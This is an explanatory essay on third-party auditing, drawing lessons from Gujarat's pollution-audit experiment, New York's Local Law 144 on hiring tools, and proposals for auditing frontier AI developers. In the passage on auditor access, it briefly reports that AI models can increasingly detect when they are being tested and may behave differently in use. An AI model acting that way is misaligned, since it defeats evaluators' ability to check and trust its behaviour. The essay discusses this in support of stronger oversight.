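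The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some misreporting remained, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement.

Average pollution also fell at plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. This estimate is less certain than the one for reporting, because it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The reductions were mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share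 of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A likely reason is that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst violations.

Duflo and colleagues could not measure how much each of the four changes contributed, because they introduced them as a package. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. They also argued that the changes depended on one another. Auditors could keep the higher fee without reporting honestly if nobody re-checked their work, and without random assignment, those known for leniency would still win customers. They tentatively estimated a net social gain of $6,000 per plant. In 2015 Gujarat began using software that assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants now pay a fixed cost.

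### What carries over to AI

The finding about incentives probably applies to AI auditing too. Gujarat's auditors were already qualified, certified and regulated, and they measured pollution much more accurately once their incentives changed, so further training would have done little. An AI testing firm that depends on vendors for its next contract has a similar reason to be lenient, although no comparable experiment has measured how often such firms are lenient.

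The remedy is harder to copy for AI audits. In Gujarat, a second reading can expose a false one because suspended particles have a legal limit, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and an agreed method of measurement. Re-checks would also work for the paired-CV test, because another firm could run the same 2,000 pairs through the same version of the tool. They might be more reliable than in Gujarat, since a saved copy of the software stays the same while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. But two competent auditors who assess a tool's wider effects on job applicants may honestly disagree. A re-check could not tell that disagreement from favouritism, and a bonus for accuracy would reward auditors for guessing what the re-checker thinks.

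A flat fee and random assignment would also be harder to arrange for AI audits than they were in Gujarat. About nine in ten of the Gujarat plants that filed audits were textile factories, whereas DSIT found that AI assurance jobs are often bespoke. Gujarat had 42 audit firms doing much the same work in the experiment's first year. Goodman and Tréhu cite an estimate by Rumman Chowdhury, then at Twitter, that there were only 10 to 20 reputable AI auditing firms. With so few firms, random assignment could send a medical AI company an auditor who specialises in hiring tools. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments in fields where auditors need time to learn a client's business.

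### Which remedies change the incentive

Supporters of an assurance market can reply that auditors have reputations to protect. Reputation encourages honest reporting most when the person relying on the report also chooses the auditor. If the vendor chooses, a reputation for leniency may be worth more to the auditor than one for rigour. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors earned higher prices even in Gujarat, but the premium had not prevented widespread false reporting.

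Buyers could make honest reporting more likely, without a new law, by hiring the auditors themselves. In the CV example, the supermarket chain would pay the testing firm, so the vendor would have no contract to withhold. The CDEI came close to this idea when it wrote that, for subjective assessments, the assurance user must set the criteria or at least agree to them. Having the chain hire the auditor would protect the chain better than the job applicants, since the chain might prefer not to hear about harm to people it never hires.

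Codes of ethics clarify what auditors owe to the people who rely on their audits. They change auditors' incentives only if a professional body can expel members who break the code and expelled members lose work. The British consortium's planned code is voluntary, so for now it would mostly help conscientious auditors do better.

Accreditation mainly raises competence, and Gujarat's certified auditors show how little it may do for honesty. It does more for honesty when the accreditor inspects finished audits and can withdraw its approval. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that financial auditors the American oversight body could inspect produced better audits than those it could not. Because Singapore's accreditation lasts one year, its assessors can regularly review past work.

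Legal liability also discourages false reports by making them expensive. Goodman and Tréhu warn that, without clear standards, fear of lawsuits could make auditors so cautious that their reports become useless.

Rules on who appoints and pays the auditor address the conflict of interest most directly, and they were part of the only package of measures discussed here that has experimental support. None of the three models that DSIT considered for assuring quality includes such a rule. One would be hard to add to a voluntary market, because a vendor that disliked its assigned auditor could go without an audit. Even in Gujarat, where plants risked closure if they did not file, about three in ten filed no report in a given year, though some of these had shut down or disputed that the rules applied to them.

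## Whether an audit market works without legal duties, standards and access

Supporters of a voluntary market expect few vendors to go without audits for long, because their investors and customers will insist on them. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that investors now ask for assurance evidence before they commit, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and procurement teams are starting to include AI governance in contracts. techUK gives no figures for these claims, and its members include firms that sell assurance.

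Critics think that companies free to choose what gets audited will choose whatever they expect to pass. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which now sits on the British consortium, recommends in *Code & conduct* (2024) that auditing laws define which systems need an audit, how auditors must work and what data companies must hand over, backed by heavy penalties. Raji and colleagues concluded in 2022 that audits alone were unlikely to make companies accountable for their algorithms.

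### Insurers and public buyers

Insurers are probably the most promising source of private demand for audits. An insurer that relies on a lenient audit may have to pay for the resulting harm, so it has a reason to prefer strict auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that audits would give insurers the standardised data they need to price AI risks, which some insurers now refuse to cover.

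But insurance only creates pressure to prevent harm that leads to claims. An applicant rejected by a biased CV-screening tool will rarely find out why, so the bias may cost the insurer nothing.

Public procurement can address harms that nobody is likely to sue over, because a government can refuse to buy a system that hasn't been audited. Brundage and colleagues want governments to do this, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. They also want governments to rule quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. Both proposals avoid a general duty to be audited, but they need the state to act, and a procurement rule binds only companies that want to sell to the government.

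### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best available test of a legal duty to audit. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, becoming the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

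The audit centres on the impact ratio. Under the final rule of the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), the agency that enforces the law, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women.

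Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection process deserves investigation. The tool in this example has a ratio of 0.70. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish that result and keep using the tool. The department confirms this in its 2023 guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, and reminds them that other laws prohibit discrimination.

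An impact ratio also cannot show why the rates differ. Unlike the paired-CV test, Local Law 144 audits normally use records of real applicants, so a low ratio may reflect bias in the tool, differences in who applied, or both.

Employers may also rely on an audit that pools records from several companies using the same tool, provided they contributed their own records or are using the tool for the first time. Suppose the employer with the 0.70 ratio joins others that together selected 400 of 1,000 men and 390 of 1,000 women. The pooled rates are 440 of 1,100 men (0.40) and 418 of 1,100 women (0.38), so the published ratio becomes 0.95, even though the first employer's own ratio is still 0.70.

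### What investigators found

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for the published audits as a job applicant would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

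The other 95% may not have been breaking the law, which covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city defines this as being the sole factor, outweighing every other factor, or overruling a conclusion that people reached by other means. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this definition, so two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer was required to have one. When they and Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, 26 replied and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

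Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios fell below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, failed that rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the students began searching, one employer had removed a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. This is consistent with companies hiding bad results but does not prove it, and the auditors' account of the market is based on their own clients.

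Hiding a bad result can make commercial sense, because a published ratio of 0.70 would help someone suing for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the fines. The fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year.

Their sample came mostly from employers that recruit Cornell graduates, and they searched only a few months after enforcement began. Later counts were not much higher. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that around 25 companies had audits in September 2024 and that the city had taken no enforcement action.

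The Ada Lovelace Institute and the research group Data & Society interviewed 17 people who offered audits or knew how the law had come about, and concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a strong auditing ecosystem that made hiring fairer. The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor was. Some firms prepared clients for audits but refused to conduct them, others audited clients and also advised them on how to improve, and a few offered to certify other firms' audits. The city does not approve auditors, but it bars audits by anyone who helped develop the tool or has a financial interest in the employer or vendor.

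The Institute found some benefits. Auditors now had a standard test, and some said the law had prompted clients to adopt wider safeguards. Wright and colleagues also heard from an employer that had stopped using such tools for its New York jobs.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The staff also called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,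 NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison does not show how many others should have. The Comptroller concluded that the department had the power to investigate without a complaint but rarely used it, although Wright and colleagues believed it had no such power. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, citing limited resources and saying it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

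New York may start to enforce the law more strictly. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, whose early priorities include algorithmic decision-making.

### Whether the market or the law failed

The law's drafting caused much of the problem. Wright and colleagues propose extending the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result. They would also require employers to file reports in a common format in one public register, and they suggest a minimum impact ratio. Private auditors could work under all of these rules.

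Better drafting would be hard to get, however, because companies would presumably lobby against a stricter law. Early versions of the existing law covered the vendors that build the tools, but the final version covers only employers and employment agencies. One of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees attributed the narrower scope to heavy lobbying by large employment companies.

New York's experience still counts more against a voluntary market than against a legal duty. Some employers there apparently withheld bad audits even though they risked a fine, and in a voluntary market they would face no penalty for doing so. A supporter could answer that vendors would be more candid in a confidential report to a buyer, because the report would not be available as evidence to every potential litigant. That is plausible, and such a report would help the supermarket chain in the earlier example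 choose a tool, but the chain's job applicants would learn nothing from it.

### Standards without a pass mark

The CDEI had wanted agreed measurements before agreed thresholds, and New York followed that order by requiring all auditors to calculate the same measure, the impact ratio. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules still left auditors to work out how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors could also omit any group that made up less than 2% of the data. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, this removed 20% of the impact ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

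A bad measurement can be worse than none if people trust it. DSIT warned in its 2025 roadmap that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm, citing a report by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. DSIT did not say how many tools the Forum had examined or what it counted as harmful, and saying that a tool "may" use a metric that "could" cause harm is not evidence that it has caused any. The figure is a good reason to check the tools that auditors use, but it does not mean that 38% of audits are wrong.

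### What a checker can see

The value of an audit also depends on what the company lets the auditor examine. A thorough audit would combine the three main kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | How the system behaves in the cases tested | Why it behaves that way, and what it does in other cases |
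| White-box | The model's internal workings, and sometimes its training data | Which features influence a decision, and where hidden faults may lie | How people use the system; large models are also hard to interpret |
| Documentary | Policies, test records and staff interviews | What the company knew, decided and did | Whether the records match the system |

The paired-CV test needs only black-box access, and it failed to flag a tool that marks down career breaks. An auditor with white-box access might notice that the model weighs employment gaps, without first having to guess that this was worth testing. Documents might show that the vendor had found the problem and sold the tool anyway. Black-box results are also becoming less reliable, because AI models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently in use.

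Local Law 144 made employers responsible for arranging an audit, but employers usually rent their tools from vendors. According to Wright and colleagues, neither employers nor their auditors normally have access to the vendor's model and training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that auditors routinely name access to data as their greatest obstacle.

British assurance firms have also had trouble getting information from companies. DSIT found that companies hold information back to protect trade secrets, but also because they do not know what an auditor needs and worry about giving away too much. The consortium's planned map of information requirements should help with that uncertainty. For companies that do not want to share, DSIT has promised only to explore "levers" in the future.

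Even the UK government's own tester, the AI Security Institute, cannot compel any company to give it a model. Brundage and colleagues credit the institute and its American counterpart with finding safety problems in unreleased models, which developers then fixed. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

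The interruption was short, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri still judge the institute highly effective. But the interruption shows that a developer's goodwill may not be enough to guarantee access, since a third party can ask the developer to stop cooperating. A British law could give the institute a right to see models, though ministers might struggle to enforce it against American companies acting at their own government's request. A private auditor has less leverage than the institute and would probably lose access more easily.

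### Audits of frontier developers

The most detailed plan for deeper access concerns "frontier" developers, which build general-purpose AI that is no more than a year behind the best. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to tell readers how much an auditor had to take on trust:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly draws conclusions about a particular system.
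- **AAL-2** requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at risks across the organisation.
- **AAL-3** would leave fewer assumptions unchecked, but nobody can yet carry out such an audit.
- **AAL-4**, also not yet feasible, would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The labels would help a buyer see when two clean reports offer very different amounts of confidence. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that test or insure AI and might profit from demand for audits, though the paper says that being listed as an author does not mean endorsing every claim.

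Brundage and colleagues keep the private auditors of the CDEI's 2021 model but change much of the rest. Auditors would examine the whole developer, including its security, its safety decisions and the models it uses only internally, rather than check one product for a buyer. Customers don't buy internal models, so they won't ask for audits of them. Auditors would choose their own tests rather than confirm the company's, and their conclusions would expire when the system changed enough to undermine them.

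They also call for urgent work on alternatives to having audited companies pay their auditors. They propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. This is closer to the licences Clark and Hadfield wanted than to anything in the CDEI's roadmap.

Some proponents of voluntary AI audits still rely mainly on insurance and procurement as incentives, and they acknowledge that partial participation is a weakness. Audits cost money, so if only careful developers buy them, careless ones gain an advantage and remain unexamined.

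Illinois has dealt with that problem by making audits compulsory instead of leaving the decision to customers. Its law SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law of its kind. Unlike New York's law, SB 315 places the duty on the company that builds the model, which has the access an auditor needs.

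Nobody will be able to judge SB 315's results until at least 2028. New York's experience suggests looking first at whether companies can avoid the law by arguing that it doesn't cover them, and whether anyone checks the audits. SB 315 also covers much less than the market the CDEI had in mind. It applies to large frontier developers, so it gives a small vendor of CV-screening software no reason to hire an auditor.
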